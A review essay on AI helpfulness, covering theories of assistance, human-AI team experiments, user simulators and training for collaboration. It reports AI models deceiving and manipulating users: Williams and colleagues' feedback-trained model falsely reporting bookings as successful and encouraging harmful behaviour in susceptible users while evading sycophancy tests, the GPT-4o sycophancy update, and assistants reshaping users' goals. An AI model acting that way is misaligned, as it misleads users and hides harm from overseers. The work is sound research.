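Only the last helper is non-obstructive. The one that blocks the garden raises the average but would leave the man much worse off if he wanted the garden. The helper that bets on the kitchen is better than the last one only if it is more than 75% sure that he wants the kitchen. At 75%, both give him an average of 8 (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 for the helper that bets), although the last helper knows nothing about his goal.

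The definition depends on what the recipient could do without help, and a helper would have to predict this for a great many goals. Someone also has to choose which goals to include. They should exclude poisoning the neighbors, and also never having a helper, since any helper obstructs that goal. A carer who keeps a toddler off the road also fails to meet the definition, unless it covers only goals that the toddler has reason to value.

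*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds this kind of judgment into its model. It draws on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. A person turns resources into *functionings*, such as living safely or seeing friends. Which functionings they achieve depends on their characteristics, their society and how they use their resources. A person's freedom is the set of combinations of functionings they could achieve.

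In London and Heidari's example, strong legs let someone use a two-story house as safe shelter, but the house stops being safe for them when their legs weaken. Their family could restore safe shelter by installing a stairlift or moving them to a ground-floor apartment. But if the person had planned to keep working in an upstairs studio in old age, only the stairlift would count as assistance in London and Heidari's sense, because assistance must advance the plans that matter to the recipient. Forcing the person to move for their own good would be paternalistic, even if the apartment were safe.

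London and Heidari's model takes account of the recipient's plans, which empowerment ignores. Under this model, a thousand switches aren't worth more than a door, and having a baby doesn't count as a loss of travel options for a couple who planned to have a family. The model also sets a minimum in each area of life that a helper may not trade away for gains in another. However, it requires the helper to know the recipient's plans, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. London and Heidari intend the model as a vocabulary for designers rather than something to program into a machine, and a designer who uses it still has to find out what the recipient's plans are.

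### When the helper can change the goal

All these approaches rely on the helper being able to discover the recipient's goals or plans, or at least leave them unchanged. But people often don't know what they want in the long run, and talking to a helper can change what they want. Some AI safety researchers conclude that "help" has no fixed target, and that we can't draw a precise line between advising people and manipulating them.

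Suppose a young woman wants to be a concert pianist, and has a 10% chance of succeeding with the best possible support. Her assistant could instead encourage her to play for pleasure with friends, a goal she would have a 95% chance of achieving. If the assistant scores 10 points for fulfilling whatever goal she ends up with, changing her mind raises its expected score from 1 to 9.5. A conversation that changes her mind could be good advice or manipulation. The assistant's designers could remove the incentive to change her mind by scoring it only on her original goal, but it would then gain nothing by telling her the odds. An honest teacher would tell her, and she might be grateful.

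Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that systems built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to reshape those intentions, because this is often the easiest way to satisfy them. In their simulations, a truthful assistant that only recommended actions could drastically change people's goals, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on them. Small pushes can add up if they always go the same way. The simulated people were very simple, so the results show that this can happen, but not how often. Mitelut and colleagues want designers to make preserving agency a separate objective and to set fixed limits on how much a system can influence people's values. An assistant with such a limit might not comment on the pianist's chances.

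Other ways of drawing the line have problems too. An assistant could compare what she wants now with what she would want if it had said nothing. This works for facts about how to reach her goal. If it tells her that the conservatory has closed, she changes her plan but still wants to be a pianist. It doesn't work for conversations that change what she values, and she would welcome some of these conversations. The assistant could instead push her only towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection, but there may be no single such conclusion. It could be indifferent to what she decides, but nobody explains something difficult well without caring whether the listener understands it. Perhaps it could care whether she understands the evidence but not what she concludes from it, which is more promising, although understanding the evidence will often determine what she concludes.

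The assistant could also rely on people's own judgment of which kinds of influence are acceptable, but an assistant that talks to millions of people could gradually change that judgment too. At the least, people would have to judge each kind of influence before being exposed to it, since someone who has been brainwashed may be happy about it afterwards.

A deeper version of the objection is that our idea of manipulation depends on seeing people as the source of their own choices. We say that a swindler manipulated someone because we trace the choice back to the swindler instead. A helper that could predict exactly how each remark would affect a person might not see choices as having such a source, and so might see no difference between its remarks and everything else that influences that person.

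An argument on the other side comes from how problem-solving works. Any general planner breaks a problem into smaller ones. Someone planning a vacation has to choose a destination, book a room and find a flight. If the part of the mind that books rooms could change the destination to wherever rooms are cheap, it would find a cheap room but ruin the vacation. A mind that solves hard problems must therefore have some way for one part to serve another part's goal without changing that goal. If there is a general principle behind this, a helper might also be able to use it to serve a person.

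This argument gives a reason to look for such a principle, but we can't learn from it what the principle is. It also isn't clear that minds work this way. People may keep the whole vacation in mind while they book the room, and sometimes they do forget the larger purpose, as when someone spends so long finding the cheapest flight that the good rooms are gone. Or the part of the mind that books rooms may leave the destination alone because it can't change it. A helper whose work consists of talking to people couldn't rely on that. The destination is also settled before the search for a room begins, whereas the pianist may still be working out what she wants while she talks to her assistant.

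The objection seems right, since nobody has an exact definition of manipulation that a very capable system could safely optimize. But ordinary helpers can still recognize clear cases. Lying to the pianist about her chances is manipulation on almost any definition, while telling her that the conservatory has closed isn't. If someone asks for help choosing a vacation and would have ended up on the same cruise whatever they had originally wanted, something has gone wrong, even if everything the helper said was true. A tester could check for this by giving an assistant many simulated users with different wishes and seeing whether their final choices still differ.

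Parents can't avoid shaping their children's goals, and we don't usually call that manipulation if the children can later disagree with them. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks that adults also need to keep practicing the skills they use to find out what matters to them, such as putting a vague worry into words or committing to something without knowing how it will turn out. He wants AI systems to move from "catering" to caring, for example by helping people express a concern instead of expressing it for them. Rousse offers no experiments, and some people may care more about their friends if a program writes the invitations. But a helper can ask a pianist what she enjoys about playing before giving her advice.

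## Measuring help by what people achieve with it

To find out whether an assistant helps, researchers have to compare what people achieve with and without it. An assistant that knows every conservatory in the country hasn't helped a pianist if she ends up with the same plan she would have made alone, or a worse one. AI companies more often report how well a system answers test questions by itself. Those results would be enough if skill at solving problems carried over fully to helping people solve them.

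### Three results and two comparisons

A complete experiment measures how well the person does alone, how well the system does alone, and how well they do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that measured all three on several tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers on two of those tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
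|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews, but a website that only wanted to remove fake reviews would have done better to use the AI alone. Comparing a person using AI with the person alone measures help. Comparing the combination with the better of the person alone and the AI alone shows whether it is worth using. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain in the first comparison augmentation and a gain in the second synergy.

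A meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

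In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't recognize fake reviews probably can't tell when the AI is wrong about a review.

Most of the experiments had people choose from a fixed set of options, and there people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), a later experiment, also found a gain in creative work. In it, 331 people wrote a marketing plan for an invented startup, and those whose assistant was personalized to them produced more creative campaigns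 than either the AI alone or people with a generic assistant.

### The same questions with and without a person

The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly predate today's chatbots, which people can question and correct. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested chatbots with 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment. Online workers, paid ten cents for each correct answer, answered some questions alone and others after a conversation with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Each model also answered every question alone 50 times.

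The models' scores were a poor guide to how well people did with them. When a model could answer only with a letter, as in many benchmarks, its accuracy differed from that of the people using it by 21 points on average. Letting it answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Working alone, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves.

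Across questions, the models' accuracy when working alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using them. Chang and colleagues estimate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two differed only by chance. The correlation with people's improvement was only about 0.27, partly because people cannot improve on questions they already answer correctly.

The people in the study did benefit. Those who first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the AI, and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But only about a third of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmarks, in which the person enters the question almost word for word, the model answers it and the person submits that answer.

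Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model always solved alone but that people got wrong with its help. In 36% of these conversations with GPT-4o, the model had given the right answer and the person had not used it. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem required. People also correctly answered some questions that the model almost never solved alone. In nearly half of these cases the model had given them the right answer, so the way they asked seems to have helped it.

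*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) separates people's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with an AI. Its 667 participants used the same two models as ChatBench's, and the two datasets may overlap. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 points and Llama by 23, with the largest gains among people who were weakest alone. Riedl and Weidmann call this improvement over working alone "synergy", but Vaccaro and colleagues would call it "augmentation".

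People with a better theory of mind did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. For example, someone who realizes that the model can't see their diagram will describe it. Some related skill, such as writing clearly, might explain the result, but general intelligence probably doesn't, because it should also have helped people working alone.

In most research on helping, the helper has to model the recipient, but here the recipient also had to model the helper. Users' theory of mind should matter less with a system that asks for whatever information it is missing. Researchers could therefore use the strength of the link between users' theory of mind and their results to estimate how much a system relies on its users to make themselves understood.

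### Medical advice

Multiple-choice questions favor a system working alone because they already contain everything the system needs, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied people who used language models for medical advice. The models did well on the cases when working alone, but people using them did no better than a control group.

Even when a model is tested alone, its score depends on how the test is set up. One widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The model had to choose one of four lettered options, from "stay at home" to "go to the emergency department now", and could not ask the patient questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the 60 basic cases from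 that study in several formats. Overall accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%, but the results for the four clear emergencies varied widely.

| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer with a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer with a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer freely | 50% |

The free answers look the most dangerous partly because the scale had no category between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". All the free answers counted as errors told the patient to see a doctor the same day. In 60% of the free answers, the model also made its advice depend on something the patient should check or report. Whether that advice is safe depends on whether the patient does so, which can't be measured in a test without patients. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, the free answers were better. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency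 care in all 25 of them but chose the right letter in only 4 of 25 multiple-choice answers.

### Guiding a user through a repair

Sometimes the helper knows what to do, but only the recipient can do it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an AI agent working for a phone company. The agent can look up the customer's account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can see the phone's screen or turn off airplane mode. Another language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

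Barres and colleagues compared three conditions to find out why agents fail. In the normal condition, the agent has to diagnose the problem and talk the customer through the repair. In the second, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls the phone directly. In the third, the agent is given every step of the solution, but the customer still has to carry out some of them.

In the normal condition, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the problems and o4-mini solved 42%. When they controlled everything themselves, their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points higher. Knowing the solution also helped, especially for o4-mini, so finding the repair and guiding the customer through it were both difficult. The comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of guiding, because the agent working alone also received a clear summary of the problem.

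The agents did worse with a customer based on a 64-year-old retired librarian than with an office administrator who is comfortable with phones. The librarian gets flustered by technical terms and shares information only when asked. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't fully model the gap between an expert and a novice, which a human adviser has to bridge by finding out how the customer thinks the phone works.

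### Finding where the help is lost

When people do worse with a system than the system does alone, there are at least three possible explanations. The system may not ask for the facts it needs. The person may not provide those facts, or may not use the advice. Or the task may not need a person, so involving one only adds mistakes.

These explanations call for different remedies, but researchers can't tell them apart from the three basic results alone. They could do so by also recording the system's advice at the end of each conversation and adding a group in which a trained interviewer questions the person and passes on only the answers. The following figures for a medical assistant are invented.

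| What the researchers measure | Right decision |
|---|---|
| System given a complete written case | 90% |
| System given the answers people gave the interviewer | 85% |
| System's advice after talking to people directly | 60% |
| What people decided after reading that advice | 50% |
| What people decided without the system | 45% |

The first 5 points are lost because people didn't know some of the facts or couldn't express them even when asked well. The next 25 are lost because the system didn't get facts that a good interviewer could have. Another 10 are lost because people didn't follow good advice, which may be their mistake or may be because the explanation was confusing. Researchers could test which by giving different people the same advice in clearer and less clear wording. The remaining 5 points are the benefit of the system's help.

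In this example, automatically following the system's advice would raise the result from 50% to 60%. The result would reach 90% only if somebody had already written up the case. A program can often find such a write-up in hotel reviews, but rarely for a pain that only the patient can feel. Even where a program could do better alone, some patients may prefer to decide for themselves.

The existing experiments cover parts of this design. In ChatBench, most of the losses with GPT-4o happened before the model gave a right answer, though the study can't show whether better questions from the model would have prevented them. Results from AM-Bench suggest they might have, since its agents rarely asked about missing details. The task could also be divided so that the person and the system each do the part they are better at. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis tested this, and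 their average gain was too uncertain to show whether it works.

### Results with newer models

Much stronger models have replaced those in ChatBench, but it isn't clear how much the gap has narrowed between what models do alone and what people do with them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians each answered 16 dermatological questions with the help of a language model. The researchers drew the questions from a set on which the model was right about 86% of the time. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have, so medical training evidently doesn't eliminate this problem.

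Better models won't necessarily close the gap between what a system achieves alone and what people achieve with it. More medical knowledge won't help a model take account of a symptom nobody has mentioned unless the model also gets better at asking about it. And if the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, people will gain more from a system that is far better than they are, but the combination will fall further behind the system working alone.

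The most direct test would be to repeat ChatBench with successive models. The questions would have to be harder, because current models probably answer nearly all the old ones correctly without a person's help, leaving little further progress to measure. ChatBench tested people without the AI only before they used the AI, so researchers would also have to test them without it afterwards to find out whether they had learned anything.

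### What simulated users get wrong

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many tests, including τ²-bench, use a user simulator instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks how well these simulators represent people. It uses τ-bench, the test on which τ²-bench builds. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests to an online shop or an airline, such as returning an order or changing a flight. For the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

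GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. The simulators behaved like unusually easy customers. A simulator would provide a full name, an email address and an order number when a person might write only that they need help with a return. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

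| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o playing the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A helper gets little credit in such a test for drawing out missing facts or calming an annoyed customer. But simulators that make the agent fail more often aren't necessarily more realistic. Agents did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions for their role.

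In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in its agent.

They also compared simulators with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks that GPT-4o never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed, so its average with the simulator was 50%. With people from the United States as customers, its average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels. With people, it completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time.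 Luck probably explains some of the difference on the tasks it had never completed, since a task with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

The simulator represented some people less accurately than others. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its results with the simulator differed from its results with people by 11.7 points on average for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested the agent only with simulated users would miss that it served one group worse.

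Training a simulator on real conversations can improve it. In ChatBench, an untrained simulator predicted how well people would do on each question with correlations of 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama. Testing the models without the simulated person gave better predictions, at 0.49 and 0.61. The untrained simulator made too few human mistakes. After it was trained on conversations about other questions, its correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65. Instructions seem to work less well. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

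The environment can also constrain a simulator. In τ²-bench, the simulated phone determines what the customer sees and can do, and reviewers found simulator errors in 16% of conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. But a simulator that follows its instructions correctly may still behave unlike a person, who might tap the wrong setting and report that it is off. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulators for broad comparisons and have people complete a smaller sample of easy and hard tasks, to check whether the same agents still perform best.

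### Asking people whether they were helped

A test with real people still needs a measure of success. τ-bench automatically checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up exactly as they should. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and about 67% of those that passed, so their judgment was almost unrelated to the check. Either could be wrong, because a solution that would satisfy the customer can fail the check, and a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order. A language model can't simply replace the human raters, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall quality higher than people did, by 18% of the scale, and rated the agent as far more human-like.

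People may be especially poor judges of help when they need it most. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might write them. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three favorably and much alike. The groups were very small, but the problem is general, because someone who could reliably judge medical advice would have less need to ask for it.

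## Training language models to help

Companies use people's ratings to train assistants, although people are often poor judges of the help they receive. Training begins with a language model learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, including repair manuals, advice columns and forums where strangers solve each other's problems. The result, called a base model, can write a helpful answer, but it can also respond to a question with ten more questions, because people write lists of questions too. Further training, called post-training, gets it to answer the question.

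*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT to help users. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones that score well on several reward signals more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Depending on the company and the signal, the ratings may come from paid workers, users who click a thumbs-up, or another language model.

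### What a rating of one answer leaves out

Suppose a man wants a toast for his sister's wedding. The assistant can write one immediately or first ask what his sister is like. A rater who sees only the assistant's next message might give the toast 7 out of 10 and the question 4, because the question doesn't provide the toast he wanted. His reply might have led to a toast worth 9, but the rater scores the question before that toast exists, so training on these ratings makes the assistant less likely to ask. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that giving the best-rated answer at every turn need not lead to the best result.

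Ratings can favor agreement for a similar reason. The man has added a joke about the groom's first marriage and asks whether it is funny. He hopes it is, so he gives a "yes" a thumbs-up. He learns at the wedding that the joke isn't funny, but nobody asks him to rate the answer again, so the positive rating stands.

An assistant trained this way can learn to flatter people without wanting to, because training strengthens whatever behavior tends to precede a good rating. The rating replaces the recipient's utility in the utility formula. The two differ whenever the recipient is mistaken about the help or can't yet know how it will turn out.

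### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is agreeing with people or flattering them when they need correction. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

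The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its account gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained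 the model to win.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied the effects of such a reward. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

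In another setting, users talk to the assistant as they would to a therapist. The researchers made a small share of these users "gameable", meaning they would approve of answers that encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognize them from what they said about themselves and to encourage harmful behavior, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

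The remedies worked only partly. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data made little difference, even when it was up to three quarters of the training data. In the booking setting, a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

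The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that the same training can make a model better at reading its recipients and worse at helping them.

### Where the agreement comes from

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human ratings to see whether raters simply preferred flattery. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its grades matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers in 92% of 299 test cases.

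| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Preference for agreement with invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

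Overall, raters preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. The exception is the large figure for Chatbot Arena, where the raters were ordinary users, like the people who clicked thumbs-up for GPT-4o. It seems to matter more who the raters are and what kind of question they are rating than whether people generally like flattery.

When a language model does the rating, its instructions matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained using judges told to play those qualities down. They had picked these qualities because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen qualities increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

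Language models show some deference before they are trained on human ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released assistants, on multiple-choice questions. When a question included a claim about the answer, every base model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further if the claim was attributed to a professor than to someone who is usually wrong. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

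When the user pushed back with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. When the user also named another answer, most post-trained models dropped high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones, whereas someone weighing evidence would give up the doubtful ones first. All the models were fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

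Later models haven't clearly improved. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models from around 2024 agreed with users' opinions much less than GPT-3.5-era models, but took a neutral position more often. A neutral answer is less flattering, but it doesn't correct anyone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people more reasons for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Sycophancy is a failure to help, but people's choices in that study did not become more polarized, even with chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic.

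### Scoring an answer by the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM changes what a rating covers. For each possible answer, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The training program scores where these conversations end up and gives the average to the original answer:

reward for an answer = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

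The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. A language model judges the engagement.

In the wedding toast example, suppose we leave engagement out of the reward. Conversations that begin with an immediate toast have an average success of 0.5 and a length penalty of 0.3, because the man has to ask for several revisions. Those that begin with a question have a success of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2. Subtracting the penalties gives 0.2 for the immediate toast and 0.6 for the question, so training now favors the question. The reasoning is the same as in the value of asking, except that simulation replaces the helper's explicit list of goals. The assistant learns which kinds of message tend to lead to higher rewards later, so it doesn't have to run the simulation when it talks to someone.

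Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. A simulated user knew the goal in each test.

| Assistant | Similarity to the intended document | Code that passed its tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
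| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The gains were modest, and the model still failed most of the tasks. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. It also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72% instead of 90%, so it had partly learned to ask more often whether or not the question was ambiguous.

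In a trial, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the comparison models, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Instructing the assistant to ask questions made people slower, partly because it kept asking unnecessary ones. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The time saved is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the participants judged the quality of their own documents.

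### How realistic the practice partner has to be

CollabLLM's simulated user is a language model told to act like a person, and such models are unusually cooperative. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was trained on messages real people wrote to chatbots.

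Then 283 people worked on a text with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. But when the role-playing model played the user, language-model judges scored the assistant trained with it far above the untrained one. That assistant had apparently learned what works with that one simulated user, much as the *Overcooked* agents had learned to rely on copies of themselves.

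In tests on recorded conversations, a larger user simulator produced a better assistant when it was trained on real messages, but not when it was a role-playing model. The simulator trained on real messages helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on finding out what the person wants.

This result seems to conflict with CollabLLM's trial, in which training with a role-playing simulator was enough to save people time. But CollabLLM compared results with a known goal, such as a finished article, and scored each answer separately by its consequences, while Suh and colleagues had language models judge each conversation as a whole. A crude simulator may be good enough when the reward is tied to an actual result.

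The simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulated users rated each of the assistant's turns. Assistants trained on these ratings met more of the requirements in a standard test than assistants trained with an outside judge, and needed less computing. But this kind of reward, the simulated user's satisfaction, taught Williams and colleagues' assistant to lie about bookings, and a checklist of requirements might not reveal such lies.

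### Training for questions and preferences together

Other researchers reward good interaction directly. UserRL, covered in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), lets models practice clarifying what a simulated user wants, planning trips and persuading people. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for completing the task, asking questions that are easy to answer, and respecting how the user likes to work. Some of its simulated users want no questions, and others want them only at the beginning.

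The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a program that needed changing, starting from instructions they had deliberately made vague. The model lost 0.1 points for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that made the user do extra work, such as reading code. A completed task earned at most 1 point, and a question of the second kind was worth asking only if it raised the expected task score by more than 0.5.

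| Model | Task score | Low effort for the user | Followed the user's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

Rewarding only the task made the model less considerate, while rewarding all three almost eliminated the conflict. The trained model asked a question in every session with vague instructions and rarely asked one when the instructions were precise. But its success rate at repairing programs from precise instructions fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

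Thirty-three people with programming experience then rated the models on 100 repair tasks. The trained model scored 3.75 overall, the original 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. Participants said the trained model resolved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the original and 85% for GPT-5. They therefore liked the better questions even though they did not get noticeably more done. Some still found the questions generic or too frequent.

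### A separate model of the user

An assistant could also have a separate component that only keeps track of the user, much as Cao and colleagues' robot had a separate network for estimating abilities. In 2025, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues proposed such a component, called TOM-SWE, for programming agents. One advantage is that the user could read and correct its records. An assistant that treats someone as a beginner may keep explaining things they already know, and they can correct this more easily if the assumption is written down.

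Knowing the user also gives the assistant more to agree with. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Including previous conversation also raised inappropriate agreement, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Training therefore needs to reward the assistant for using what it knows about the user for the user's benefit.

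### Proposals to train the wish to help

The methods above mostly train an assistant's capacity to help, by making it better at asking, predicting and adapting. Its aim is still whatever the reward measures. A few researchers want to build in concern for people as an aim in itself.

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, defines kindness as a motivation to maximize another's reward. In his proposed training method, the model answers a person, writes the person's likely reply, and then swaps the two names. It receives the reward that it would have received in the person's place. Hewson acknowledges that this method assumes people want what the model wants and ignores anyone outside the conversation. He reports no experiments. The method is meant to supply the weight *w* in the utility formula but does little to estimate the utility that *w* multiplies, so a model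 trained this way could be motivated to help people and still give them what it would want itself.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that AI should have something like "maternal instincts". He reasons that AI may become much more capable than people, and that a mother is a rare case of a more capable being that puts a less capable one first. "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself," he said that November, when he also said that work on the idea had not really begun.

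In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tries to implement Hinton's proposal in a very small world, where the AI starts as the child. A "mother" network stops its harmful choices and teaches it to judge them, then leaves. The child can earn points by doing its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game, but people sometimes ask for water and must get it within two steps. The water may be poisoned, and replacing it takes one step.

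The child has a fixed list of harms, a learned score for how acceptable each action is, and a rule that forbids actions scoring below 0.5 whenever a better one exists. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

| Action | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | It poisons someone |
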